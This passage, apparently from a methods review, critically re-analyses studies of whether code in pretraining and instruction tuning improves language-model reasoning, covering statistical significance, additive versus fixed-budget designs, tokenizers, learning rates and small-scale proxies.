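The same arithmetic works for CosQA, E-KAR and JEC-QA. Ma and colleagues state that CosQA has 604 questions, and its scores match 284 and 305 correct answers. For E-KAR, eleven of the twelve different scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 335. A random score would do so only about 3% of the time, so E-KAR very probably has 335 questions. Every JEC-QA score is a multiple of 0.1%, as it would be on a test of 1,000 questions. The question counts for E-KAR and JEC-QA are inferred only from this arithmetic.

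Applied to the counts, the unpaired formula from the previous section gives a standard error for each gap. In the table, z is the gap divided by that standard error.

| Test | Right answers, text arm | Right answers, code arm | Questions | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 8 | 9 | 22 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| JEC-QA | 270 | 287 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| E-KAR | 108 | 121 | 335 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
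| CosQA | 284 | 305 | 604 | 1.2 | 0.23 |

None of the gaps is close to statistically significant. ScienceQA is missing because Ma and colleagues don't report how many questions it has, and the number can't be determined from the scores. However, the code arm leads there by only 0.13 points.

Because both arms answered the same questions, a paired test could give lower p-values for the code arm's leads. On E-KAR, where the code arm is 13 questions ahead, the lead would be significant if the arms disagreed, with one right and the other wrong, on fewer than about 40 of the 335 questions. Two models at this accuracy typically disagree on about 75. On JEC-QA the limit is roughly 75 disagreements, and a typical pair would have about 200. On logic, one arm leads by a single question, so the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1 regardless of how many questions the arms disagreed on.

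The study had little chance of detecting realistic gains. Assuming typical disagreement, the true difference would have to be about 29 points on logic, 7 on E-KAR, 6 on CosQA and 4 on JEC-QA for these tests to detect it 80% of the time.

Some of the scores are also close to what guessing would produce. A model that guesses on 22 four-option questions gets eight or more right 16% of the time and nine or more 7% of the time, so neither arm's logic score is clearly better than guessing. CosQA offers two options, so guessing would score about 50%. The text arm scored slightly below that, and the code arm scored 50.50%, the best of the pretraining results. Ma and colleagues count the code arm's score as a gain in code reasoning, but a score so close to chance is little evidence of reasoning.

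Even so, the two models may well differ a little. All five accuracies rose, and if each independently had an even chance of rising or falling, all five would move in the same direction only one time in 16. Across the four tests in the table, the code arm answered 722 of 1,961 questions correctly and the text arm 670. That lead of 52 is about 1.8 standard errors in an unpaired test. With typical disagreement between the models, a paired test would raise it to about 2.5, which would be significant. But 21 of the 52 extra answers come from CosQA, which is about code, and without it the figures drop to 1.3 unpaired and about 1.8 paired. The total also leaves out ScienceQA, where the gap is close to zero. Ma and colleagues released their trained models, so anyone with the hardware could rerun all the questions and do the paired test properly. Even then, the result would describe only one training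 run of each recipe.

### The published p-values

The conference version reports very different p-values: 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ for logic, 2.0 × 10⁻²⁵ for law, 0.014 for science, 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ for analogy and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for CosQA. Ma and colleagues obtained them from a t-test "on the predicted scores" and call the results statistically significant. Their 2023 preprint gave no p-values, and its accuracies were the same except for a difference of a hundredth of a point on CosQA.

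These numbers cannot come from a test of accuracy. On CosQA, where the question count is not in doubt, the code arm got 21 more questions right than the text arm. The p-value is smallest if the code arm also got every question right that the text arm did. The exact test then gives the probability that 21 coin tosses all land the same way, which is about 10⁻⁶. The published p-value is smaller than this minimum by a factor of about 10³⁴.

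The published p-value for logic also can't have come from a paired t-test on the 22 pairs of right and wrong marks. When one model is ahead by one question, as here, that test can't give a p-value below 0.33. The published value is slightly smaller than the roughly 5 × 10⁻⁶ the test would have given if the code arm had answered all 22 questions correctly.

Ma and colleagues don't define "predicted scores", but the most likely candidates are the perplexities that the program compares to choose an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question's four options have perplexities of 20, 21, 22 and 23 in the text arm and 16, 17, 18 and 19 in the code arm. Both arms pick the first option, so they get the same mark. If something similar happens on every question, their accuracies are identical, but a t-test on the perplexities finds a steady gap of about 4 and gives a tiny p-value. The test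 correctly detects that one model has lower perplexities, but this doesn't show which model is right more often. Two models with different vocabularies would have different perplexities anyway.

This also explains how a lead of 0.13 points on ScienceQA could come out as significant. If the significance test uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, a lead this small can reach the 5% level only if the benchmark has more than 4,000 questions. At that size, the code arm would also have to get right every question that the text arm did.

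An appendix repeats the procedure on high-school mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a large English exam benchmark. The text arm scored 24.16% in mathematics and the code arm 24.91%, which fits 65 and 67 right answers out of 269. In physics they scored 20.00% and 26.67%, or 30 and 40 out of 150. Ma and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for both differences. But a lead of two questions can't give an exact p-value below 0.5, and the physics gap is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two arms are treated as independent samples. Guessing yields 25% on MMLU, so most of the physics gain comes from the text arm scoring below chance. Huang and colleagues note that models score around chance on MMLU until they reach the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues concede that their models do poorly on these questions but consider the relative improvement "trustworthy",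 which these results don't support.

### Pretraining or instruction tuning

To find out at which stage code helps, Ma and colleagues also added code during instruction tuning. They tuned both text-only models twice, once on text instructions alone and once on text and code instructions together. They also tuned the code arm on the mixed instructions, which gives a model trained on code at both stages.

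| Model | Logic | JEC-QA | ScienceQA | E-KAR | CosQA | MBPP (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6B, text instructions | 36.36 | 25.20 | 44.45 | 30.45 | 45.20 | 0.00 |
| 2.6B, with code instructions | 40.90 | 26.10 | 43.44 | 28.66 | 48.18 | 5.61 |
| 13B, text instructions | 40.90 | 24.50 | 42.94 | 26.27 | 47.52 | 0.00 |
| 13B, with code instructions | 40.90 | 26.40 | 43.41 | 27.46 | 51.99 | 1.88 |
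| 2.6B, code at both stages | 40.90 | 27.10 | 41.90 | 27.20 | 52.48 | 24.88 |

The design is additive again. The mixture adds about 150,000 code instructions to about 250,000 text instructions, so the models that got code were also trained on 60% more instructions. The study had no control with 150,000 extra text instructions. The code instructions also include the training sets of CosQA and MBPP, the two code tests. Training on hundreds or thousands of questions in a test's format gives a model an advantage on that test that may not carry over to other coding.

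Even so, the practice did little for CosQA. After it, the small text model scored 48.18% and the model with code at both stages scored 52.48% (317 out of 604). The higher score is the best CosQA result in the paper, but it is not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Ma and colleagues infer from the mixed results on logic, law, science and analogy that code does more for general reasoning in pretraining than in tuning. This claim is about the difference between two gains, and that difference needs its own standard error. On logic, the gain for the small model was one question at either stage. On law, it was 1.7 points in pretraining and 0.9 in tuning. The largest contrast is on E-KAR, where code in pretraining raised the score by 3.9 points and code in tuning lowered it by 1.8. Those effects are 5.7 points apart, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points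 without pairing and perhaps 3.6 with it. For the 13-billion-parameter model, however, code in tuning raised the E-KAR score by 1.2 points. The study therefore leaves the question in its title unanswered for general reasoning. Later experiments studied the two stages separately. *To Code or Not to Code?* covers pretraining, and *Unveiling the Impact of Coding Data Instruction Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models Reasoning* covers instruction tuning, using six base models.

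The clearest change in general reasoning between the two stages is a loss that code did not cause. After tuning on text instructions alone, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 119 right answers on E-KAR to 88, a drop of 2.6 standard errors. Ma and colleagues suggest that tuning on wide-ranging dialogue makes a model answer more expansively and reason less well. Alternatively, tuning on requests and replies may make the wording of the test template less natural to the model, which would change the perplexities without affecting reasoning.

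### The order of the data

The abstract's third finding is that a "dynamic mixing strategy" helps a model learn to reason step by step. Ma and colleagues tested this by tuning the code arm three times, varying how text and code were mixed over four phases. One run kept the ratio of text to code at 5:3. Another increased the share of code, moving from 7:3 to 5:5, and the third moved from 5:5 to 7:3. If the phases were equally long, code made up 37.5% of the data in every run, so all three runs used the same amount of each kind of data.

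The results are nearly indistinguishable. With a constant, growing and shrinking share of code, the models answered 7, 8 and 9 logic questions correctly. On law they scored 27.3%, 26.7% and 27.1%, and on analogy they answered 96, 95 and 92 of 335 questions correctly. The shrinking share did best on CosQA, where it answered 11 more of the 604 questions correctly than the worst mixture, a difference of about 0.6 standard errors. It did worst on ScienceQA, with 41.90% against 43.76% for the constant mixture. Ma and colleagues recommend starting with more code, arguing that code is logical and may activate reasoning early, but they recommend a constant mixture for law, science and analogy. The differences are too small to need an explanation or to support separate advice for each domain.

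The run with the shrinking share almost certainly appears in two tables, because its six scores in the preprint are identical to those of the model presented as having code at both stages. The conference version changes the E-KAR score to 27.46 in one table and leaves it at 27.20 in the other. Only 27.46 corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 335. If the two are the same model, the row for code at both stages shows the run that did best of three on logic, CosQA and MBPP. Using the constant mixture instead would have put 31.82% in the logic column, which is lower than the score of the model with no code.

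### Reasoning supplied in the question

Ma and colleagues also examined chain-of-thought. With it, the text arm's score on E-KAR rose from 32.24% to 69.55% and the code arm's from 36.12% to 72.84%. On ScienceQA, both arms rose from about 46%, the text arm to 68.76% and the code arm to 70.30%.

This reasoning came from the data sets, not the models. Both data sets include written explanations of the answers, which Ma and colleagues put into the input. The explanation they print for the analogy about speed, time and distance works through all four options and ends by naming the correct one. They don't say whether they removed such endings before the test. Either way, a model that receives the explanation mainly has to match it to an option, which is closer to reading comprehension than to reasoning.

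The study concludes that the code arm makes better use of chain-of-thought. If so, the explanations should help the code arm more than the text arm. They added 36.7 points for the code arm and 37.3 for the text arm on E-KAR, and 24.2 and 22.8 on ScienceQA. On E-KAR, the code arm led by 13 questions before the explanations and 11 after, so it seems to have kept the lead it already had, whatever caused it.

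### Losses on other tasks

Ma and colleagues also tested whether code hurts performance on four tasks that need less reasoning, three of them multiple choice. With code in pretraining, accuracy rose from 54.14% to 54.30% on C3, a reading test, but fell by 1.2 points on OCNLI and 1.6 points on CMNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With code in tuning, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on C3 and rose by less than one point on the other two.

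The fourth, DuReader, tests whether a model can extract an answer from a passage. Its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, fell from 15.29 to 8.73 with code in pretraining and from 34.85 to 25.05 with code in tuning. Gaps this large would be statistically significant on any test with about 200 questions or more, even under the least favourable assumptions about how the scores vary. The statistical evidence for these losses is stronger than for any of the gains on logic, law, science or analogy.

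Ma and colleagues changed their description of these results between versions, though the numbers stayed the same. In the preprint, they wrote that adding code in most cases "has little negative impact" on other tasks and even brings some benefits. In the conference version, they wrote that code in most cases "may negatively impact" other tasks. The second description is more accurate, since scores fell in five of the eight comparisons. They did not change the abstract, in which they claim better reasoning "almost without negative transfer on other tasks" and leave out the largest effect outside programming.

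Something other than code could explain the loss in pretraining. Zeng and colleagues list DuReader, with the labels removed, among the public data sets in their training text. Ma and colleagues name several of the same data sets as sources for their rebuilt text, but not DuReader. The model in the text arm may therefore have been trained on DuReader passages before it was tested on them. This cannot explain the loss in tuning, because both tuned models started from the same PanGu model. The loss in tuning could still be an effect of the mixture, for example if 150,000 programming exercises taught the model a style of answer that overlaps less with the reference answers.

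### Writing code

The result that survives is the least surprising one, that pretraining on code improves code generation. Adding code to pretraining raised the BLEU score on MBPP from 0.52 to 5.06, while adding the same amount of text left it at 0.45. After tuning on the same kinds of instructions, including the MBPP training set, the model with code in pretraining scored 24.88 and the one without scored 5.61. Both had trained on MBPP, so that training alone can't explain the difference. The other two mixing orders scored 23.68 and 23.42, so the high score was not a fluke of one tuning run.

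BLEU measures how closely a program's text matches a reference, so a correct program with unusual variable names can score badly, and a program that fails because of one missing bracket can score well. The scores therefore show that the code arm produces text much more like the reference Python, but not how many of its programs work. The vocabulary may also have contributed to the difference, since only one arm had tokens suited to indentation. This hardly matters to a developer who wants a model to write Python, because anyone who adds code would probably choose a suitable vocabulary too.

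The paper's best evidence on writing programs that work concerns models trained by other people. Ma and colleagues copy scores from a public leaderboard for Meta's Llama 2 and for Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. On HumanEval, where a program must pass tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 20 of the 164 problems (12.2%), and Code Llama at the same size solved 55 (33.5%). The difference is 4.8 standard errors, calculated without pairing the results by problem.

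The paper's most promising sign of a benefit outside programming comes from the same leaderboard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 3.49% to 5.16%. These scores correspond to 46 and 68 correct answers out of 1,319, a gap of 2.1 standard errors. The 13-billion-parameter model improved from 10.84% to 12.13%, a gap of one standard error. Both gains are small and start from a very low base. Code Llama also had all of Llama 2's training plus more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of code from the effect of longer training.

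## Controlled training experiments: matching the amount, source and kind of data

Researchers who train both of the models they compare can control how much text and code each one gets. But they have to decide what to hold constant, and that decision can change whether code appears to help or hurt.

### Adding code or replacing text

Let f(T, C) be the expected score of a model trained on T billion tokens of text and C billion tokens of code. An additive design estimates

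f(T, C) − f(T, 0)

which is what the code contributes on top of the text. A fixed-budget design estimates

f(T − C, C) − f(T, 0)

which is the value of the code minus the value of the text it displaces.

Researchers can hold computation constant instead of tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, and Magnusson and colleagues use this formula to estimate the computation in their experiments. Equal tokens mean equal computation if the arms have the same architecture, but an arm with a larger vocabulary uses more computation per token. Ma and colleagues' code arm used 9% more per token, so at equal computation it would have trained on about 8% fewer tokens.

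An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text scores 50% on a reasoning test, each doubling of the text adds 5 points, and each token of code counts as 0.4 tokens of text. A model trained on T billion tokens of text and C billion tokens of code then scores 50 + 5 log₂((T + 0.4C)/100).

| Design | Text (billions) | Code (billions) | Score | Change from text only |
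|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | |
| Code added | 100 | 50 | 51.3 | +1.3 |
| Code replaces text, same tokens | 50 | 50 | 47.4 | −2.6 |
| Code replaces text, same computation, 9% dearer tokens | 46 | 46 | 46.8 | −3.2 |
| More text added instead | 150 | 0 | 52.9 | +2.9 |

The same code raises the score by 1.3 points or lowers it by about 3, depending on the comparison, and all of these results are correct. The additive figure applies to a developer who has run out of good text but can train for longer, while one of the other two applies to a developer with a fixed budget.

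The last row is the control that an additive study needs if it is to say anything about code in particular. It splits the additive effect in two:

f(T, C) − f(T, 0) = [f(T, C) − f(T + C, 0)] + [f(T + C, 0) − f(T, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding code instead of an equal amount of extra text (−1.6 points here), and the second is the effect of training for longer (+2.9 points). An additive gain can therefore come entirely from longer training.

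### Both designs in one experiment

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used both designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models of about 374 million parameters on English web pages and source code from GitHub. In the fixed-budget design, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from 0% to as much as 90%. In the additive design, they kept the text at 132 billion tokens and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also prepared a text-only control of the same total length for each additive mixture, and trained every combination of mixture and design with five seeds.

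For each task, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the share of code in the data. The table gives some of the slopes as the predicted change in percentage points when code rises from none to half of the data. The tasks come from BIG-bench, a large collection of miscellaneous tests.

| Task | Fixed budget | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit arithmetic | +3.1 | +8.6 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | +6.1 | +19.9 |
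| Word parts with a shared meaning | −4.7 | −2.5 |
| General knowledge | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| Reasoning about fantasy scenarios | −2.4 | −3.1 |
| Whether an indirect reply means yes or no | −0.7 | +0.3 |

On arithmetic, the additive gains are about three times the fixed-budget ones. Part of the difference must come from the doubled training and from keeping all the text, but the regression tables don't show how much, because they list no text-only controls for arithmetic. The last row changes sign between the designs, as in the invented example, though both effects are close to zero. More surprisingly, general knowledge accuracy also fell in the additive arms, although those models had trained on all the same text, so losing text can't fully explain the drop.

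The controls are most informative on two tasks for which Petty and colleagues trained the models further before testing them. The first is translating sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula. On the harder sentences, whose phrases appear in unfamiliar positions, the fitted lines give 24% for the half-code additive models and 15% for text-only models trained for just as long. The second task is turning active sentences into passive ones, where the half-code models reach 64% and the equally long-trained text-only models reach 82%. Code therefore helped with formal output but hurt with ordinary English, and the amount of training explains neither result because the compared models trained equally long.

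These lines are rough summaries. The fixed-budget and additive series start from the same text-only models, yet their lines start 6 points apart on five-digit arithmetic. In the fixed-budget series, arithmetic performance peaked when code made up 40–50% of the data and then declined, which a straight line can't represent. The column labelled R² should give the share of variation that each line explains, but it lists 0.997 for a nearly flat line and 0.706 for the steepest arithmetic slope, so it probably gives the unexplained share instead.

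To test for an overall pattern, Petty and colleagues shuffled the code percentages within each task and recalculated the slopes. For multiple-choice tasks under a fixed budget, the real slopes were more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002) and had a higher upper quartile (p = 0.006), but their average did not differ significantly. The researchers write that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, but the test better supports the view that code improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others.

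### How much code, and when

For *To Code or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at Cohere pretrained 64 models under fixed budgets, most with 470 million parameters and some with 2.8 billion. In one set of experiments, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the data. The average score over eleven reasoning tests was highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model. It held steady up to 75% code, then fell to 18.3% below the text-only model at 100% code.

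These percentages are relative. The text-only model of the same size scored 49.0% after 400 billion tokens, so the 3.4% gain is probably about 1.7 points. Scores for factual knowledge fell by a relative 3.4% at 25% code and 31% at 75%, or roughly 0.3 and 3 points from a base of around 9.5%. Aryabumi and colleagues report no repeated runs, and reasoning scores changed little between 25% and 75% code, so the experiment supports a broad range of acceptable shares rather than an optimum at 25%.

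Their headline result, an 8.2% relative gain in reasoning, comes from another experiment. Each model in that experiment trained on 400 billion tokens, and some received most of the code early. An appendix gives the absolute scores before and after cooldown, a final phase of 40 billion tokens in which the learning rate (the size of each training step) falls and the data is of higher quality. For every recipe in the table, a fifth of the cooldown data was code.

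| Recipe (470 million parameters) | Reasoning before cooldown | Reasoning after cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half code throughout | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| All code, then mostly text | 53.3 | 52.1 |

The headline gain is 4 points, 53.0 versus 49.0. After cooldown it shrinks to 0.8 points, and the other two recipes score below the model that had trained only on text until then. Only 8 billion of that model's 440 billion training tokens were code, under 2%. Perhaps a small amount of good code at the end of training provides most of the benefit, since cooldown without code did not improve the third recipe's reasoning, while cooldown with code added 1.9 points.

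The text-only score of 49.0 may also have been low by chance. The half-code recipe's average hardly changed when training doubled, from 52.0 after 200 billion tokens to 51.8 after 400 billion. But cooldown raised the text-only model's score by 5.1 points and changed the others by between −1.2 and +1.9. A second text-only run would help to settle this, since every gain in the middle column depends on the 49.0.

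The mostly-text recipes also differ from the baseline because they restart training from a finished model. The published recipes include no model that trained on text, restarted, and trained on text again. The half-code recipe avoids this problem, and its lead before cooldown was 2.8 points, or 5.7%. The main text gives 3.2%, which doesn't match the appendix. At 2.8 billion parameters, all the recipes in the written comparisons include code, so the comparisons confirm which order works best but not the gain over text alone.

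### Separating programs from explanations

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They divided a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven domains, two of which involve code. "Code" contains working programs with comments and explanations removed. "Code-NL" contains code mixed with prose, such as a worked problem in finance or physics with code snippets between paragraphs. They then removed the "Code" domain and sampled proportionally more from all the others, including "Code-NL", to keep the total number of training tokens the same.

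The models are mostly mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks. With pure code in its data, the main model scored 14.38% lower on average in mathematics. Its scores fell most on harder tests, by 22.64% on MATH and 47.16% on OlympiadBench, but rose 0.4% on GSM8K's school problems. The models almost certainly trained on a small part of the 10-trillion-token corpus. An appendix describes 24,000 training steps of 2,048 sequences for a 16-expert model, and each sequence would have to be about 200,000 tokens long to cover the whole corpus.

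These percentages are relative too, and the appendix gives absolute scores only for four smaller models. The last column below averages the scores on the seven or eight mathematics tests that the appendix lists for each model, since the published averages don't match those scores.

| Model | Published average with code | Without code | Published gap | Gap on the listed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
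| 32 experts | 36.20 | 38.52 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| 16 experts | 31.60 | 32.91 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| 5 billion parameters | 45.13 | 46.56 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| 1 billion parameters | 20.08 | 25.11 | −5.0 | −1.2 |

On the listed tests, code lowered these models' mathematics scores by about 1 to 2 points. The published averages may include other tests, but they need checking. In the four other areas, the 32-expert and 16-expert models have identical averages even though their individual scores differ, which looks like a copying error.

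The four smaller models only partly match the main model's pattern, although Zhao and colleagues say they show the same one. On MATH-500, all four do better without code, as the main model does, by 2.8 to 7.4 points. The two largest gaps are each about 2.5 standard errors, treating the scores as independent. On OlympiadBench, all four do better with code, by 0.9 to 3.6 points, while the main model does 47% worse. On Minerva-Math, the main model does 71.53% worse with code, while two of the smaller models do worse and two do better. The 32-expert model's score there is 27% lower with code, but this is a drop of only 3.7 points, consistent with 27 right answers out of 272 instead of 37.

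The evidence on science is more consistent. On ARC-Challenge, all four smaller models scored higher without pure code, by 2.4 to 7.8 points. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so chance in training could explain some of these differences. Chance is much less likely to explain the effect on programming, where the 5-billion-parameter model's average fell from 35.4% to 23.1% without code.

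### Why the results disagree

The three pretraining studies all used fixed budgets, at least in part, but they differ in what they count as code, what the code replaces and what they test.

| | Petty and colleagues | *To Code or Not to Code?* | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as code | GitHub files, including comments | GitHub files, in some arms with web markup and documents | Programs without comments or explanations |
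| What code replaces | Web pages | Web pages, books, papers and encyclopedia articles | All other domains, including mathematics and code mixed with prose |
| Tests of reasoning | Arithmetic, sentence conversion and assorted tasks | Common sense, reading and easy science | Mathematics up to olympiad level, science, common sense |
| Repeated runs | Five per mixture | None reported | None reported |

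Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies included explanations, web pages and documentation in their definition of code, and that this mixed material produced the reasoning gains. Consistent with this, Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere found that a code-only model's reasoning average rose by a relative 6.3% when they replaced 15% of its data with GitHub issues, questions and answers from programming forums, and notebooks. But that model had otherwise trained on no prose, so almost any prose might have helped it. Zhao and colleagues kept Code-NL in both arms and describe no arm without it, so their experiment measures the effect of pure code but doesn't show whether mixed material produced the earlier gains.

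The choice of data that code replaces may matter more. For a small change, a fixed-budget effect is the value of the added tokens minus the average value of those removed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a billion tokens adds 1 unit to a mathematics score if it is code, 0.5 if it is web text and 5 if it is mathematics. Replacing a billion tokens of web text with code then raises the score by 0.5. If one-fifth of the replaced tokens are mathematics and the rest are web text, they are worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, and the replacement lowers the score by 0.4. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the arm without code trained on more mathematics. If code made up 20% of the mixture, removing it would increase every other domain by a quarter. They acknowledge that spending more of the budget on code leaves less for mathematics. Replacing the code with web text alone would show how much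 of the loss comes from this reduction in mathematics.

The choice of tests explains some of the remaining difference. None of Cohere's eleven reasoning tests covers mathematics. In a separate check on GSM8K, Cohere's small models improved from 2.9% to 4.12% when trained with code at every stage, a gain of about 16 of the 1,319 problems, or 1.7 standard errors. Petty and colleagues tested bare arithmetic, which is closer to running a program than to proving a theorem. But test selection can't explain everything, because Zhao and colleagues used HellaSwag and PIQA, two common-sense tests that Cohere also used. Zhao and colleagues' main model did about 2% worse on each when trained with code, while Cohere's average, which includes both tests, rose.

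The studies are therefore compatible if the value of code depends on the other data in the mixture. Ordinary GitHub code seems to be a reasonable substitute for some web text when the aim is structured output, arithmetic or simple reasoning, but clean programs seem to be a poor substitute for mathematical data when the aim is hard mathematics. This evidence does not establish how code affects performance on law or analogy.

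Zhao and colleagues also tested their own alternative to code, which was mathematical examples that set out their steps explicitly. They replaced some of the existing mathematics with these examples, keeping the total amount constant. To find the examples, they trained a classifier to tell code from other text and applied it to mathematical documents. The average mathematics score rose by a relative 17.56%, with gains on hard tests and a loss of 6.29% on GSM8K. This comparison is better matched than the removal of code because the replacement comes from the same domain. However, the selected examples may also be better in ways other than structure, such as being more complete.

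### Taking code apart

If structure is what helps, corrupting it should remove the benefit. Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this during instruction tuning in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*. They built one set of 120,000 programming requests with answers in ten programming languages and another of 120,000 requests in ordinary language. They then made altered copies of the code set by removing spaces or comments, renaming variables to meaningless labels, swapping comments for unrelated ones, or rewriting programs as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English. They report 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

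One study compared four versions of each of 14 models: untuned, tuned on code, tuned on ordinary language, and tuned on an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions tuned on code was best on 64% of the natural-language tasks and on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks. Since these are two of the four versions, one of them would be best about half the time even if tuning made no difference. The natural-language result is therefore only slightly better than chance, while the result for mathematics and code understanding is substantially better.

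The ordinary-language requests come from a different collection than the programming ones and cover different topics, so comparing the two sets varies more than the format, even though Waheed and colleagues call them parallel. The corrupted copies allow a much better controlled comparison because they start from the same requests and answers. In these copies, changes to structure hurt performance more than changes to names and comments, especially in mathematics and code. Even absurd or misleading comments did little damage.

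However, their "structural" group combines pseudocode and flowcharts, which often matched or beat real code outside code generation, with the numbered English steps, which generally did worst. An average over this group can't show that structure itself is what matters. The individual results are more useful because they show that models can do without working syntax, but that a plain English description of the same procedure is not an adequate substitute. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that running code is not essential, though it suggests that explanation in prose is not sufficient either.

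The copies have the same number of examples but not the same number of tokens. Pseudocode and flowcharts are much shorter than the programs, so their good results came from less training data. Models tuned on one language wrote worse code than those tuned on all ten, which Waheed and colleagues take as a sign that variety helps. But each single-language set has about 12,000 examples, a tenth of the ten-language set, so size could also explain the difference. Waheed and colleagues give standard errors in their charts but describe no repeated training runs. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model that wrote the training answers, also graded code generation, so it may have favoured its own style.

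### One tokenizer, and settings that suit each arm

Both arms should use the same tokenizer, as in Cohere's experiments, where every model had the same vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. This removes the differences in size and scoring that affected Ma and colleagues' comparison, but the choice of tokenizer still affects how much code a "half code" mix contains. If the tokenizer was designed for prose and splits programs into 50% more tokens than necessary, a budget of 50 billion code tokens holds a third less code. Researchers should therefore report the amount of each kind of data in bytes as well as tokens.

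Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue against using the same training settings for both arms in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus, one with more duplicates removed, using three training seeds. At one learning rate, models trained on the original version did better both at predicting text and on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, models trained on the other version did better on both measures.

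The reason is visible in a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, a a measure of how well the training data point the model towards lower error on the test text, and h a measure of how sharply the error curves along the way. The change in error is approximately

−ηa + η²h/2

and more negative is better. Suppose data set A has a = 1 and h = 10, while B has a = 0.8 and h = 4. At η = 0.01, A changes the error by −0.0095 and B by −0.0078, so A is better. At η = 0.1, the changes are −0.05 and −0.06, and B is better.

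Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare each data set at its own best settings, because a developer would tune the settings before an expensive run. Using identical settings measures the effect of changing the data alone, whereas tuning separately measures the difference between two finished recipes. The second comparison is usually more useful, provided that both recipes get the same number of tuning attempts. If chance moves each run's score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five equally good runs will be about 1.2 points above average. An author who tunes a new recipe five times and runs the baseline once can therefore expect a lead of that size even if the new recipe is no better.

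The learning-rate schedule also needs to fit the length of training. Most schedules start high and end low, and the final decline, or cooldown, improves the model. If a researcher wants a text-only control at 100 billion tokens and takes a copy halfway through a 200-billion-token run, the copy's learning rate will still be high, so it will score worse than a model whose schedule ended at 100 billion. The text-only model at Cohere gained 5.1 points in cooldown, although better data contributed to that gain. Comparing partly trained models is less of a problem when every arm stops at the same point of the same schedule. Magnusson and colleagues found that such comparisons identified the winning data set as well as comparisons of finished small models that used the same amount of computation.

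Zhao and colleagues used a constant learning rate, which avoids the mismatch but never lowers the rate at the end of training. Their result might change with a cooldown, given how much the Cohere ranking changed during one.

### Matching computation after pretraining

In instruction tuning, a fair comparison can match either the number of examples or the number of tokens. Reinforcement learning is harder to match because the model generates its own training data. If answers are 2,000 tokens long in one arm and 4,000 in the other, the second arm will have generated twice as many tokens after the same number of steps. Matching the arms on steps, tokens or processor time therefore gives three different comparisons.

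The length of answers during testing needs the same care. *Budget Internalization* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed limit on answer length. These models improve near that limit and then level off, even when the test allows longer answers. At a low test limit, they look much better than the model they started from, but that model often runs out of space before giving an answer, and a missing answer counts as wrong.

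The paper's remedy is to interrupt the starting model at the limit and make it answer from what it has written so far. With a total allowance of about 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME, a mathematics competition, and by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Some of the GPQA gain is luck, since each question has four options and a forced guess is right a quarter of the time. Even so, without this control, researchers would have credited the training recipe with a large improvement in scientific reasoning when much of the gain came from finishing on time. Researchers can avoid the problem by plotting accuracy over a range of answer lengths for both arms.

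### From small models to large ones

All four studies of code used models of modest size by current standards, so their practical value depends on whether the recipe that wins at small scale also wins at large scale. Magnusson and colleagues found that models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, but accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, small models predicted the ranking with a hundred-thousandth of the large models' computation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained copies of the large models themselves. They also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several small sizes and extrapolating, but none was more efficient than ranking the recipes at one size.

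Measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer, instead of its accuracy, helped more. Accuracy changes only when the model's preferred answer changes, and small models are often near guessing, but the probability of the correct answer can rise long before that. Using such probabilities, Magnusson and colleagues predicted over 80% of the large-model rankings on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests with 0.01% of the computation. This should help studies of code, which are otherwise expensive to repeat.

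However, their large models used preset rules for settings such as the learning rate, and Wang and colleagues object that real developers tune these settings. They compared rankings of 23 data recipes from a 125-million-parameter model with those from tuned 1-billion-parameter models. At a common learning rate, the rankings often disagreed badly. When they trained the small models at a tiny learning rate, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. In the formula above, a tiny η makes the η² term negligible, so the ranking depends only on *a*.

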